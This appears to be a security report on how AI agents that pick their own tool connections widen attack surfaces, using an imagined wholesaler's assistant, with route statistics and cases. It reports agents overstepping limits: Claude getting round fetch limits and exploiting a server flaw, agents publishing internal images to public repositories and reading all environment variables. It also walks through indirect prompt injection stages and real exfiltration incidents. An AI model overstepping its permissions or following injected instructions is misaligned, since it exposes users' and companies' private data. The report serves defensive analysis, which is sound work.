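# Attack surfaces created by AI agents that choose their own data connections

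## Fixed integrations, agents and the connections between them

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It plans a step, calls a software tool to carry it out, reads the result, and repeats until it has finished the task. Companies now connect agents to mailboxes, customer databases, document stores and chat systems, and let them choose which of these to read and where to send what they find. Conventional business software moves data between the same systems, but along paths its programmers specified in advance, so a security reviewer can read those paths before any data moves. An agent chooses much of the path only as it works, which changes both what an outsider can attack and what a defender can check.

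The rest of this report uses an imaginary wholesale company as its example. The company runs a fixed integration, which is conventional software that moves data between systems along a path set in its code. Every night, this program copies new orders from the sales database into the accounting system. The company also gives its staff an assistant, which is an agent with six tools. A tool is a function that an agent can call. The assistant can read customer records, read the company mailbox, search shared documents, fetch a web page, send email, and post to a chat channel shared with suppliers. Staff type requests in ordinary English, and the assistant chooses which tools to use. A route is the sequence of tools, agents and services through which data or instructions pass in one run.

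### Reading an attack surface from code

The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines an *attack surface* as the points on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to get in, have some effect, or take data out. *Measuring the Attack Surfaces of Enterprise Software*, by Manadhata, Karabulut and Wing, applies that idea by counting four kinds of resource. Entry points are the methods (callable pieces of a program) that receive data from outside, and exit points are the methods that send data out. Channels are the means of connecting, such as a network socket. Untrusted data items are files, cookies or database records that an attacker might write before the system reads them, or read after the system writes them. Each resource's weight is the harm an attacker could do with it divided by the effort of gaining the access it requires.

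The researchers tried this on a component of SAP's business platform, NetWeaver. They gave each input parameter a weight of 35 and each exchange with another system a weight of 1, then divided the sum by 1 for public methods and by 18 for internal ones. A public method with two parameters and three exchanges scored (2 × 35 + 3 × 1) / 1 = 73, while the same method behind an internal interface scored about 4. Over three versions, the component grew from 63 entry and exit points to 67 and then 75, and its total score rose from 4,649 to 5,298.

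The weights rest on judgement, since the team derived them from SAP's own severity ratings for possible attacks. The list of points has a firmer basis, because a program built the component's call graph (a map of which methods call which) from the source code and picked out every method that exchanged data with the outside. Nobody had to run the component. The more precise way of building the graph could not handle large programs, and the faster way counted too much. A security reviewer can tolerate an overcount, which wastes some inspection time, more easily than an undercount, which could hide a way in.

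The nightly integration would give such a tool very little to do. Its code reads from one database and writes to one accounting system.

### The agent loop

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for Australia's industry department, divides the agent's loop into planning, acting and observing. The model plans how to make progress on the task, the agent acts through one of its tools and observes the outcome, and the model plans again. The software around the model, called a harness, turns the model's output into actions and turns the outcomes back into input for the model. The harness can also pause and ask a person for approval. Further software, which the study calls the scaffold, gives the model access to particular tools, to memory and to other services. The loop lets the agent try something else when an attempt fails, which is most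 of the reason for using an agent.

At each turn, the model decides what to do next from the text in its context. The assistant's context contains the company's standing instructions, the employee's request, descriptions of the six tools, and the results of earlier tool calls. An email that the assistant reads in its second step is therefore part of the input to its third.

The call-graph method is much less useful for agents, because a reviewer can read every line of the harness and learn little more than that it will run whatever permitted call the model outputs. *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the two kinds of system from an auditor's perspective. In conventional software, security problems enter through fixed interfaces and spread along control and data flows that the code defines. In an agent, the contents of the context drive the choice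 of action, so problems can enter through anything that ends up there, such as a retrieved document, a tool's output, a stored memory or a message from another agent. The paper gives the example of a deleted file. The deletion may follow from a user's request or from a misleading passage in a retrieved document, and the low-level record looks the same in both cases.

### One tool call, step by step

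Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that agent applications use to discover and call tools. When MCP's maintainers announced the current version in July 2026, they reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of their main development kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). At the same time, Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reported over 950 MCP servers in the connector directory for Claude models. A connector is a packaged set of tools that links an agent to an outside service, such as Slack or Dropbox.

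The application that the user sees is the host. An MCP server is a program that offers tools, and it may run on the user's own machine or on a computer elsewhere. Inside the host, a small component called a client handles the connection to each server. Suppose that the assistant gets its mailbox tool from an MCP server, and that a clerk asks whether a certain customer has complained about late deliveries. Following the sequence in Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview*, the call goes like this:

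1. The host connects to each server that the company has configured and sends a request named `tools/list`.
2. Each server returns its tools. Every tool comes with a name, a description in plain language, and an input schema, which is a formal statement of the arguments the tool accepts. The mailbox server might return a tool named `search_mail`, the description "Search the company mailbox", and a schema with one required text argument, `query`.
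3. The host merges the lists from all its servers into a single registry and puts the definitions into the model's context, beside the clerk's question.
4. The model outputs the name of a tool and a value for each argument. Here it picks `search_mail` and writes a query with the customer's name and the words "late delivery". It could also have answered without calling anything.
5. The host looks up which server offers that tool and sends it a `tools/call` request with the name and the arguments.
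6. The server runs the search and returns the matching emails as text. Other tools may return images, audio, or links to further material.
7. The host adds the result to the context. The model reads it and either answers the clerk or picks another tool, in which case the process resumes at step 4.

Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025) describe much the same sequence in *Parasites in the Toolchain* and note that once a first request has triggered a tool, later calls may proceed with no user watching. In the Model Context Protocol standard, *Tools* (2026) describes tools as "model-controlled" and recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call and that the application show the user a tool's inputs before sending them. These are "should" clauses, so an application can conform to the standard without following them. Assistants from different companies may therefore differ in whether they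 ask the user before sending an email.

The input schema can require that an email have a recipient and a body, and that both be text, but it does not determine who the recipient is or what the body contains, which are the facts a security reviewer would most want to know.

The protocol does not connect one tool to another. The specification gives the example of a shopping server. A call to `create_basket` returns an identifier, `bsk_a1b2c3`, and the next call, `add_item`, needs that identifier as an argument. The model has to copy it from the first result into the second call. Customer data gets from the assistant's records tool to its email tool in the same way. No configuration file lists a connection between those two tools. The connection exists only in runs where the model copies something from one to the other.

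When an agent has a large collection of tools, even the set of tools the model sees can change during a run. Loading every definition at the start can use about 150,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models process text), according to the Model Context Protocol guidance for application developers. The guidance suggests giving the model a search tool instead, which uses about 2,000 tokens because full definitions enter the context only when a task needs them. The assistant has only six tools, so it can load all their definitions at the start.

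### Links from one agent to another

An agent can also connect to other agents. Reid and colleagues count any channel through which one agent affects another as a link. Their examples are a structured call between programs, a message in ordinary language, and a file system that both agents read and write.

Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google introduced in April 2025, is a protocol for structured links between agents. Ghumare (2026) explains it through four objects in the developer guide *A2A v1.0*. An agent card is a file, normally at a fixed web address, that states who an agent is, what it can do and how to authenticate to it. A message carries text, files or structured data. A task is a unit of work with an identifier and a state, such as "working" or "completed", and an artifact is whatever the task produces. To get help, an agent reads the other agent's card, sends a message, follows the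 task and collects the artifact. It learns nothing about the other agent's tools, memory, model or plan, whereas an MCP server lists the tools it offers. If the wholesaler's assistant used A2A to ask a supplier's agent for a delivery date, the wholesaler could record the question and the answer, but the protocol would not show which systems the supplier's agent had passed the question to.

The assistant has no A2A tool, but it does have the supplier chat channel. If a supplier connects its own agent to that channel, the two agents can affect each other even though nobody at the wholesaler set up a link. Such accidental connections may be more common than deliberate ones for now. Reid and colleagues concluded from conversations with selected companies in mid-2026 that organisations rarely connect agents across business functions on purpose. The main exception was programming, where commercial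 agents already start worker agents to handle parts of a job in parallel. Agents working for different people could still come into contact through shared documents, calendars and code. Because the researchers chose which companies to consult, these findings indicate a pattern but don't measure how common it is.

### What a reviewer can establish beforehand

Before the company switches either system on, a security reviewer might ask the same questions of both.

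| Question | Nightly integration | Six-tool assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Which endpoints does it contact? | The sales database and the accounting system | The services behind the six tools. Web addresses and email recipients stay open until the run |
| Which fields does it move? | Those in the code, such as order number, items, price and date | Unknown. Any text the assistant has read can go into an email or a chat post |
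| In which direction? | From sales to accounting | Clear for each tool alone. Which reading will feed which sending is unknown |
| With which credentials? | One service account that reads orders and writes ledger entries | The accounts behind each tool. Which of them a request will use is unknown |
| When? | Every night | Whenever someone asks, with as many calls as the task seems to need |

The assistant's credentials still give the reviewer an outer limit, because an assistant with no access to the payroll system cannot read payroll data from it, whatever anyone asks. To be cautious, the reviewer can also assume that everything the assistant can read may end up anywhere it can send data. But this assumption does not distinguish an assistant that has answered harmless questions for a year from one that forwarded the customer list yesterday, and a company that acted on it strictly would have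 to remove the tools that make the assistant useful.

The integration is not perfectly transparent either. Its orders may include a delivery note, a free-text field where customers can type anything. A hostile customer could try SQL injection, wording the note so that a carelessly written program passes part of it to the database as a command. But the reviewer can look for that flaw in the code, and the programmers can fix it. After that, the integration handles the note only as text. If a customer writes "send the customer list to this address", the integration will copy the sentence into the accounting system without acting on it.

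### Sources, sinks and injected instructions

But when the assistant reads the same sentence in an email, that sentence enters its context alongside the clerk's request. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) defines prompt injection as placing instructions in external content to make a model do something its user did not ask for. This report uses the term indirect prompt injection from here on to stress that the attacker never talks to the agent, but puts instructions in content that the agent will read and then follow. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) traces the weakness to the technology itself, which has no inherent distinction between instructions and data. Developers can add the distinction from outside by training a model to favour one over the other, or by marking which text is data.

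Teaching material on agent security, such as course slides from UT Austin, pairs an untrusted source with a dangerous sink. A source is a tool whose output an outsider may control, and a sink is a tool whose use can cause harm or send data out. The assistant's mailbox is a source because anyone can write to the company. Shared documents become a source if outsiders can edit them or an employee saves an outsider's file among them, and customer records do too if customers fill in any of the fields. Those records are also the private data that a thief would want, and Zhao and colleagues put tools that read such data in a separate class. Sending email and posting to the supplier channel are sinks. Fetching a web page is both a source and a sink, because the page may contain an attacker's text and the requested address, which can include customer data, reaches whoever runs the site.

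## How an agent forms a route while it works

The wholesaler's assistant may take different routes in answer to the same request, even when its code, tools and permissions haven't changed. Suppose a clerk types, "Marsh Foods says its deliveries keep arriving late. Find out what's going on and sort it out." On Monday the assistant searches the mailbox, finds two complaints, looks up the customer's record and posts a question to the supplier channel. On Thursday another clerk types the same words, but by then the supplier has emailed an apology with a link to its new timetable. This time the assistant reads the apology, fetches the web page and emails Marsh Foods.

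### What determines the next call

Call the context at step t *c(t)*. From it the model produces a probability for each possible next call. The software draws one call, *a(t)*, according to those probabilities, and the harness adds the call and its result, *r(t)*, to the context:

a(t) ~ P(a | c(t)), then c(t+1) = c(t) + a(t) + r(t)

The sign "~" means "drawn from", and "+" means adding text at the end. The context before any call is *c(1)*. Each result stays in the context, so a small difference early in a run can lead to a large one later.

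The clerk's request to "sort it out" could mean writing to the customer, the supplier or both, so the model has to choose an interpretation before it can pick a tool.

Tool definitions also influence the choice, down to details that a person would hardly notice. *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (Li, Qiao and Gao, 2026) examined a collection of 367,174 MCP tools and found 169 named `send_email`, with 78 different sets of arguments. The researchers then offered five recent models pairs of tools that differed in only one respect. When one email tool called its recipient field `to` and the other called it `recipient_id`, the models picked the `recipient_id` tool between 1% and 10% of the time. When the field was called `receiver` instead of `recipient_id`, the figure was 35% to 51%. The researchers attribute this difference to `recipient_id` suggesting an internal identifier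 rather than an email address. When the tools differed only in name, the models often picked whichever came first in the list.

A specific request overrode these preferences. When the user wanted to copy someone in and only one tool had a field for that, all five models chose that tool. The team switched off the models' extended reasoning or set it to the minimum, so agents that reason at length before each call may be less sensitive to wording. An earlier paper, *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (2025), reports that some edits to a tool's description increased its use as much as tenfold in GPT-4.1 and a small Qwen model. The wholesaler's assistant has only one tool for sending email, but it would have to choose between tools if the company installed a connector with its own email tool.

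Many agents also keep notes from earlier runs and load them into later ones. If the assistant had such a memory, a note saved in March that a supplier replies only in the chat channel could change where the assistant sends a question in June. A reviewer who saw only the June request would not find the reason for the change.

The remaining influence is chance. A setting called temperature controls how often the software draws something other than the model's most probable output. Suppose that at each of three steps the model gives one tool a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1. Two runs choose the same tool at any one step with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, and at all three with probability 0.82³, or about 0.55. Setting the temperature to zero removes most of this variation but leaves the difference between Monday and Thursday, which came from the mailbox. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for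 LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) likewise argues that small differences in what tools return can send an agent down different paths even when the software always takes the most probable output.

### How much routes vary in practice

*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) tests how much an agent's route varies by chance alone. Six models each performed 19 office tasks ten times, for 1,140 runs. The ten tools were simulations that always returned the same output for the same input, so any variation had to come from the models. The temperature was 1.0, the default for most providers.

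Yagubyan compared the runs in two ways. *Tool sequence similarity* compares only the names of the tools, in order. It counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one run's sequence into the other's, divides by the length of the longer sequence, and subtracts the result from 1. If the assistant searches the mailbox, reads a record and posts to the channel in one run, and adds a document search between those steps in another, the score is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. *Argument consistency* compares what the agent passed to the tools. At each step, it divides the number of argument values that both runs share by the number that appear in either.

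The scores averaged 0.87 for tool sequences and 0.69 for arguments. Vague requests, such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow", lowered them to 0.79 and 0.52. Over ten runs of a task, the models averaged 1.6 to 3.3 distinct tool sequences, depending on the model.

Yagubyan calls the variation in arguments benign because it did not predict whether the agent completed the task. Variation in the tool sequence did predict this, with a 90.2% success rate for the more consistent half of the model and task combinations and 61.2% for the rest. A security reviewer still has reason to worry about the arguments, because they can determine whether a completed task leaks data. An agent that emails an answer to a supplier's question uses the same tool sequence, and may complete the task, whether or not it pastes the customer's full record underneath.

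When runs differed, the first difference appeared in the first two calls 60% of the time, so Yagubyan concludes that a monitor could check just those calls. But even the hard tasks took only three calls on average, so runs had little room to first differ later. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may be more consistent, though a live mailbox would add variation that the simulated tools excluded by design.

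### Counting the routes

A cautious reviewer who tried to list every route in advance would have to cover 6 + 36 + 216 + 1,296 = 1,554 possible tool sequences for the assistant, assuming six tools, up to four calls and repetition allowed, compared with one for the nightly integration. Allowing a fifth call would raise the assistant's total to 9,330. Adding a seventh tool instead, with the limit still at four calls, would raise it to 2,800.

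Many of these sequences could not leak private data. Three of the tools read it (customer records, the mailbox and shared documents), and the other three can send it out (email, the supplier channel and the web fetch). A leak requires a reading call before a sending call, so the safe sequences are those in which every sending call comes before every reading call. In a sequence of k calls, the switch from sending to reading can fall in k + 1 places, including the very start or end, and each call can use any of three tools, which gives (k + 1) × 3^k safe sequences.

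| Calls | Possible sequences | Safe by order | Private read before a send |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 36 | 27 | 9 |
| 3 | 216 | 108 | 108 |
| 4 | 1,296 | 405 | 891 |
| Total | 1,554 | 546 | 1,008 |

About 65% of the possible call sequences could carry private data out. The share is zero for a single call and 69% for four calls, so letting an agent work longer on a task creates more ways for private data to leave, even if the agent gains no new tool or permission.

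These counts cover what the assistant could do, and it would use very few of the sequences. No user's request leads to four consecutive posts to the supplier channel, and Yagubyan's models kept to two or three sequences per task. The counts also far understate the number of possible disclosures, because they ignore arguments such as an email's recipient and text, which can vary enormously within a single tool sequence. A list of the 1,554 sequences therefore wouldn't show a reviewer where the customer list might go.

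### Four questions for an auditor

If listing routes beforehand achieves little, the company may have to trace the route after something goes wrong, for example if Marsh Foods' credit limit turns up in the supplier channel. *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents*, by Li and colleagues, contrasts conventional software with agents using four questions.

| Question | Conventional software | Agent |
|---|---|---|
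| Where did the risk enter? | Usually through a fixed input, a software component, a system resource or the network | Possibly through a retrieved document, a tool's output, a stored memory or another agent's message |
| How did it spread? | Along control and data flows that the code defines | Through the agent's goal, context and reasoning, and possibly on to later sessions or other agents |
| Why did the action happen? | Explicit logic, a configuration file or a permission triggered it | The model chose it in light of its context, its reasoning and the feedback from earlier steps |
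| What did it cause? | Damage to the system, such as altered files or stolen data | The same damage, and also corrupted memories or later tasks that drift off course |

"Why" may be the hardest of these questions for the wholesaler to answer. Its logs would record that the assistant read the customer's record at 10:02 and posted to the channel at 10:03. They would not record whether the assistant included the credit limit because the clerk's request seemed to call for it, because a supplier had asked about it by email, or because the model was summarising carelessly. The deleted file in Li and colleagues' example poses the same problem, and they propose a graph that links each action to the material that led to it. What the incident caused can also stay unknown for a long time, since a false note in an agent's memory does no harm until a later run loads it.

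The comparison is based on reasoning about how the two kinds of system work, and nobody timed auditors on real incidents. The researchers use it to motivate their own method.

### How far the contrast holds

The table also simplifies conventional software. Many programs load plugins while they run. Others use webhooks, which notify another system of an event by calling a web address. An administrator can change that address on a settings page without changing any code, and a company may have forgotten who set up a webhook or why. Conventional routes can also depend on the data. For example, an ordering program might send German orders to one warehouse and French orders to another.

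Some leaks from agent products also follow a conventional path. When a user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approves a command and chooses "Don't ask again", the agent saves the command in a local settings file, along with any password it contains. InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) reports that some of these files ended up in public code repositories. The security firm Apiiro counted 2,539 exposed credentials in 1,994 repositories, including those it found in other files and in chat transcripts, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Code's "Don't Ask Again" File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026). A reviewer who read the feature's code could have predicted that the settings file would collect passwords, because this didn't depend on the model making an unusual choice.

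Developers can also confine a model to a fixed workflow. The wholesaler could write ordinary code that searches the mailbox, uses a model to label each complaint "late", "damaged" or "other", and sends one of three standard replies. A misleading email might get the wrong label, but at worst it would get the wrong standard reply. A reviewer could read this system's routes as easily as the nightly integration's.

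The remaining difference is that the webhook and the ordering program's rule are written down before any data moves. A forgotten webhook may take weeks to track down, but it is in some settings table, and whoever finds it can read when it fires and where it sends data. The ordering program's rule about German orders is a line of code. The assistant has no line of code telling it to fetch a link that comes with an apology. Its tendency to do so is spread across the model's numerical weights, and in practice people learn about it by running the assistant and watching what it does.

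Like other programs, a model with randomness removed should in principle produce the same call from the same context. To use this, a reviewer would need to know the contexts in advance, and they include emails that nobody has written yet. Who can change a route also differs. Redirecting a webhook requires access to its settings, whereas the supplier changed the assistant's route on Thursday by sending an apology.

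How much of this matters for a product depends on how many of the choices its developers leave to the model, and the label "agent" doesn't show how many that is.

### Unplanned routes without an attacker

The supplier in the example meant no harm, and agents have also taken unplanned routes without an attacker, both in real use and in tests. The evidence is uneven, though, and some of the best-known demonstrations used planted instructions.

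In *How Deep Research Agents Can Leak Your Data* (Embrace The Red, 2025), the security researcher Johann Rehberger describes such a case in ChatGPT's deep research mode, where an agent may spend ten minutes or more searching the web and the user's connected services. OpenAI required custom connectors for this mode to offer exactly two tools, `search` and `fetch`. This does not limit the agent to reading, because a search query also sends text to the service that runs the search. Rehberger connected his own server, which logged every query, and an account on Linear, a service for tracking software work. The agent combined details of a production system and its credentials from several Linear tickets and sent them to his server.

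Rehberger had planted instructions to make the leak more likely, so his result does not show how often an agent would leak data without them. Data can still take this path without an attacker. OpenAI's documentation stated that ChatGPT could use information from connectors in its web searches, and Rehberger found that those searches went to Bing and Shopify. In a separate, accidental case, ChatGPT's research included an old ticket that still contained test instructions Rehberger had written for Devin, a different agent. After reading the ticket, ChatGPT apparently began looking for a Slack tool to post a message.

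In the count of 1,008 sequences, the wholesaler's document search is classed as a tool that only reads. If an outside company hosts those documents, the search also sends every search term to that company, so the count is too low.

An agent can also disclose data just by reading it, because when its model runs on the provider's servers, everything the agent reads is sent there as part of the context. Roleke, a blogger, planted realistic passwords and keys in six software projects and recorded what two coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Claude Code, sent to their providers. He asked them to look around the code and help with the setup. Both agents sent at least one secret in every project on every run. The test was small, and the request more or less invited the agents to open configuration files, but a developer might make the same request on any working day.

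*A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a case from the security company NordLayer in which a coding assistant went further than its task required. During a routine code review, the assistant could not find its configuration file, so it read all of the machine's environment variables instead and leaked live passwords. Environment variables are named settings that programs share, and they often include passwords. NordLayer has a commercial interest in such stories because it sells AI Scout, a product for monitoring AI use at work that Udinmwen had covered in *Businesses can now see how employees actually use AI* (2026).

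A missing feature on GitHub, the code-hosting site, led AI agents to make internal images public. The security company Glow found more than 13,000 internal images from developers at over 300 organisations in public repositories there, according to The Hacker News' *AI Coding Agents Exposed 13,000 Internal Images, Including Billing Records, on GitHub* (2026). In each case Glow examined, a developer had asked an agent to show reviewers that a visual change worked. Until 1 September 2026, GitHub's command-line tool could not attach images to a pull request, a proposed code change awaiting review, and images stored in the private repository appeared broken to the reviewers. The agents therefore created separate public repositories for the images, usually under the developers' personal accounts, where their employer's security team did not see them.

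Glow reproduced the behaviour in its lab with Claude Code and a toy Minesweeper project. The agent was told to keep only one file in the project's repository, and it noted in its recorded reasoning that images there would not display for reviewers anyway. It concluded that it had to host the two screenshots elsewhere and created a public repository for them. Each step is a sensible response to an obstacle, but the last one publishes company data.

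Glow sells software that it says can stop such actions, and it has not published how it found or counted the images. Developers at about a third of the affected organisations also used gitshot, a small open-source program for uploading screenshots, so some of the images may have come through a path that somebody had programmed. The lab run tested only one agent on one task, but it shows that an agent can arrive at this route with no hostile text in its context.

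Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude acted on real websites and systems in ways nobody had intended. Claude submitted a sensitive form, accessed restricted data, got around limits on its web-fetching tool, and used a software flaw to run commands on a server. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude could not finish the task as set and worked around the restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal, notified the agencies, and withheld details that might expose weaknesses in the affected systems. It also suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

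The cases don't show how often such failures happen, because Anthropic selected them for what went wrong. They suggest that vague instructions contributed, which fits Yagubyan's finding that vague requests made agents less consistent. Anthropic thinks some failures might not have happened if the tasks had specified the targets, the permitted actions and the limits of the network, but adds that people give agents ambiguous tasks every day.

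## How outsiders' text can steer a route

The supplier who emailed an apology changed the assistant's route unintentionally, but an attacker can write an email to change it on purpose. This attack, called indirect prompt injection, only requires a place to put text where an agent will read it. The attacker doesn't need a stolen password or a flaw in the company's code.

### Why models confuse data with instructions

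A model receives its context as a single sequence of tokens. Developers can mark which text is data, but the model processes the markers as tokens too. Training a model to favour the user's instructions makes the right response much more likely, but no separate mechanism checks who wrote an instruction before the model acts on it. Willison (2025) writes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that developers can tell a model to ignore injected instructions, but attackers can phrase those instructions in endless ways, and the model doesn't respond the same way every time.

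Willison coined the term "prompt injection" by analogy with SQL injection, in which a hostile delivery note, for example, could carry commands into the database through the nightly integration. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the customer's text to the database separately. A language model has no separate input for commands, so a clerk's request and an attacker's email both reach it as text.

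Making the assistant ignore every instruction it finds in an email would not help either, because the user may want some of them followed. Suppose a clerk asks the assistant to sort out a complaint from Marsh Foods, and an email from the company says, "Please send the corrected invoice to our new accounts address." The clerk may well want the assistant to do this, but a thief who wanted the invoice could write the same sentence. Whether the assistant should comply depends on who wrote the request and what that person is entitled to ask for, and the wording settles neither. Accounts staff fall for forged invoices for the same reason, though they can at least telephone the customer. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder.

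### An attack in three stages

Suppose that an attacker sends the wholesaler an email that looks like a complaint about a late delivery. Further down is a passage addressed to AI assistants, which presents a request for customer data as part of some routine procedure. Nothing happens until a clerk asks the assistant who has complained about late deliveries this week. The attack then goes through the three stages that Zhao and colleagues describe:

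1. **Ingestion.** The assistant searches the mailbox and finds the attacker's email among the genuine complaints. The whole email enters its context.
2. **Collection.** The model follows the passage and calls the records tool, which returns customer data.
3. **Disclosure.** The model calls the email tool, with the attacker's address as the recipient and the customer data as the body.

The assistant then answers the clerk's question, perhaps correctly. If the application runs tool calls without asking for approval, the clerk may notice nothing.

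Each of the three tools worked as its makers intended, and each call was within the assistant's permissions. The attacker did not break into the model, the host or any server, or intercept any traffic. Zhao and colleagues assume an attacker whose only abilities are to place text where a tool will retrieve it and to receive data at some address. This attacker doesn't need to know which tools the victim has installed. A conventional intruder would have to find a path from the mailbox to the customer database, but here the model finds it, using the same planning ability that makes it useful to the clerk. A hostile tool description can have a similar effect, but the victim must first install the attacker's tool.

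Zhao and colleagues blame MCP for letting text retrieved by one tool influence calls to any other, and for lacking a fine-grained way to limit what a tool may do during a particular task. They also outline attacks that go beyond theft. A message in a shared chat channel could lead an agent to run a command on the user's computer, or alter a start-up file so that the attacker's program runs again in later sessions.

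### The lethal trifecta

In June 2025, Willison coined the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. If any one is missing, an attacker cannot steal data through the agent this way, because there is nothing to steal, no way to reach the model, or no way to get the data out.

The wholesaler's assistant has all three:

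| Role | Tools | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Reads text that an outsider may have written | Mailbox, web fetch | 2 |
| Reads private data | Customer records, mailbox, shared documents | 3 |
| Can send data out | Email, supplier channel, web fetch | 3 |

Choosing one tool for each role gives 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 combinations, some of which use the same tool for two roles. For example, the mailbox can deliver the hostile text and also supply the private emails the attacker wants. If outsiders can edit the shared documents and customers can fill in fields of their own records, four tools read untrusted text instead of two, and the total rises to 36.

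Suppose the company now adds a tool that can run any command on a computer. It can download a page, open a file and upload it elsewhere, so it fills all three roles, and the original 18 combinations become 3 × 4 × 4 = 48. If the company instead removed the web fetch, which is both a source and a sink, from the original six tools, only 1 × 3 × 2 = 6 combinations would remain. But an attacker needs only one that works, so to rule the theft out, the company would have to remove every tool that fills one of the three roles.

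A list of tools may also omit some of the ways data can leave. Willison points out that loading an image, or offering the user a link to click, can send data to whoever runs the web address. If the application displays images from addresses that the model writes, the assistant could leak data without calling any of its three sending tools.

### How common the ingredients are

Zhao and colleagues surveyed MCP servers to find out how many real tools could serve in such an attack, and first published the results in September 2025. They took 1,360 servers from three public directories, connected to each and collected descriptions of 12,230 tools. A language model sorted the tools into the three roles, and three people checked its answers. Based on their descriptions, 5,666 of the tools were potentially usable in an attack.

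The team then ran the tools in Cursor, a programming application with a built-in agent, using planted text and fake secrets where possible. A tool counted only if the log recorded it bringing in outside text, reading sensitive data or sending such data out. They found that 1,062 tools (8.7%) could do at least one of these things, and 370 servers (27.2%) offered at least one such tool. Only two tools could do all three.

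Of the confirmed tools, 487 could bring in outside text, 406 could read private data and 190 could send data out. Multiplying these numbers gives an upper bound of about 37.6 million combinations, and nobody has tested more than a tiny fraction of them. The figure assumes that one user has installed every tool, but a real user installs a few servers and faces only the combinations among the tools on those servers.

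The count of individual tools may be too low. About 30% of the servers needed access tokens that the researchers found hard to get, for instance because the service required a credit card or a company account. Others depended on complicated software or ran unreliably. A tool could therefore fail the check because the researchers could not get it working. The sample also left out servers that were not packaged to run immediately on the researchers' own machine, so it is less informative about the hosted connectors that many companies now use. The ecosystem has also grown. The collection that Li, Qiao and Gao examined in 2026 held thirty times as many tools. Many of the servers in the census probably have few users, although 82 of the 370 had at least 100 stars on GitHub, a rough sign of developers' interest.

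Zhao and colleagues also tested ten complete chains, each with one tool per role, and ran each chain ten times in Cursor with automatic execution switched on. Nine of the chains leaked data at least once, and the attack succeeded in 36 of the 100 runs. The most successful chain, which worked eight times, fetched a web page, read a local file and sent an email. The chain that never worked combined a web scraper, a work-planning board and a tool for creating folders in a music collection. The researchers suggest that a model is harder to lead from one tool to the next when the tools are barely related. If so, ordinary office tools are more dangerous together than a random selection, and the wholesaler's 18 combinations deserve more concern than their share of the 37.6 million would suggest.

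The researchers then tested the web page, file and email chain on different models in five applications, using three styles of hostile text and running each five times. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted the attack in all 75 of their runs. Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked in 53 of 75, and DeepSeek R1 in 45 of 60. The paper places the root cause in MCP rather than in the models, but these results show that the choice of model can decide whether the attack works. The application can matter too. GPT-4.1 leaked in 9 of 15 runs in OpenAI's Codex and in only 3 of 60 elsewhere.

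All these runs used automatic execution. A person who had to approve the email might have stopped it, but Zhao and colleagues cite usage statistics in which about 20% of new users and over 40% of experienced users let an agent proceed without any approval.

### Thefts from single products

Researchers have demonstrated thefts of this kind against widely used products since 2023. Willison's article lists 17 cases, including EchoLeak, a flaw in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot that became public in June 2025. He writes that the vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the exit through which the data left. This blocks the third stage of the attack, but the model may still read hostile text and follow its instructions to collect private data, so another exit would make the theft possible again.

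A route that can leak data is harder to close when the product depends on it. GitHub's MCP server, which researchers exploited in May 2025, lets an agent read public issues (reports that anyone can file about a project), read private repositories and create pull requests. An attacker could file an issue whose text led the agent to copy private material into a pull request. GitHub could not just remove the ability to create pull requests, because it is part of why people install the server.

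Settings that appear to stop an agent from sending data out may fail to do so. The security firm PromptArmor showed that injected text could make Rovo, an agent made by the software company Atlassian, send out data without a click from the user. The attack bypassed the controls that organisations use to restrict Rovo's web search. *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* shows the attacker's logs, which contain tickets from Jira, which tracks work, and documents from Confluence, which stores a company's internal pages.

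The Next Web's *Four teams just broke AI agents four ways in ten days* (2026) describes an experiment, disclosed in July 2026, in which researchers connected an agent to a victim's inbox and emailed it from an account they controlled. The emails passed the normal spam filters. In more than half of cases, the agent saved the attacker's instructions to its long-term memory without warning the user. The false memory then influenced later sessions, and deleting the email would not have removed it.

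In the same month, Manifold Security reported that other browser extensions could make Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent, read a user's Gmail, documents and calendar. This attack used a forged click instead of injected text. Manifold said it had told Anthropic about the flaw in May and that it still worked eight releases later. In August 2026, Adversa AI's *Grok chat history leak* (2026) described disguised instructions that made xAI's chatbot disclose full chat histories without a click from the user.

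Most of these cases come from researchers looking for flaws, often at firms that sell protection against them. The cases show that the attacks work on real products, but a company can't use them to estimate how likely the next attack is to succeed against its own agent.

### How often injections succeed

Measured attack success rates in 2026 range from 0.1% to over 90%. Much of the variation comes from the model, where the hostile text appears, and how much the attacker can learn between attempts.

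*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian et al., 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made over 271,000 attempts against 13 models. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent performed the harmful action and concealed it. Participants succeeded 8,648 times, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5% depending on the model. They could see the whole conversation, unlike a stranger emailing the wholesaler. A model's family and training predicted its resistance better than its general ability did, so a company can't assume that a more capable model is safer.

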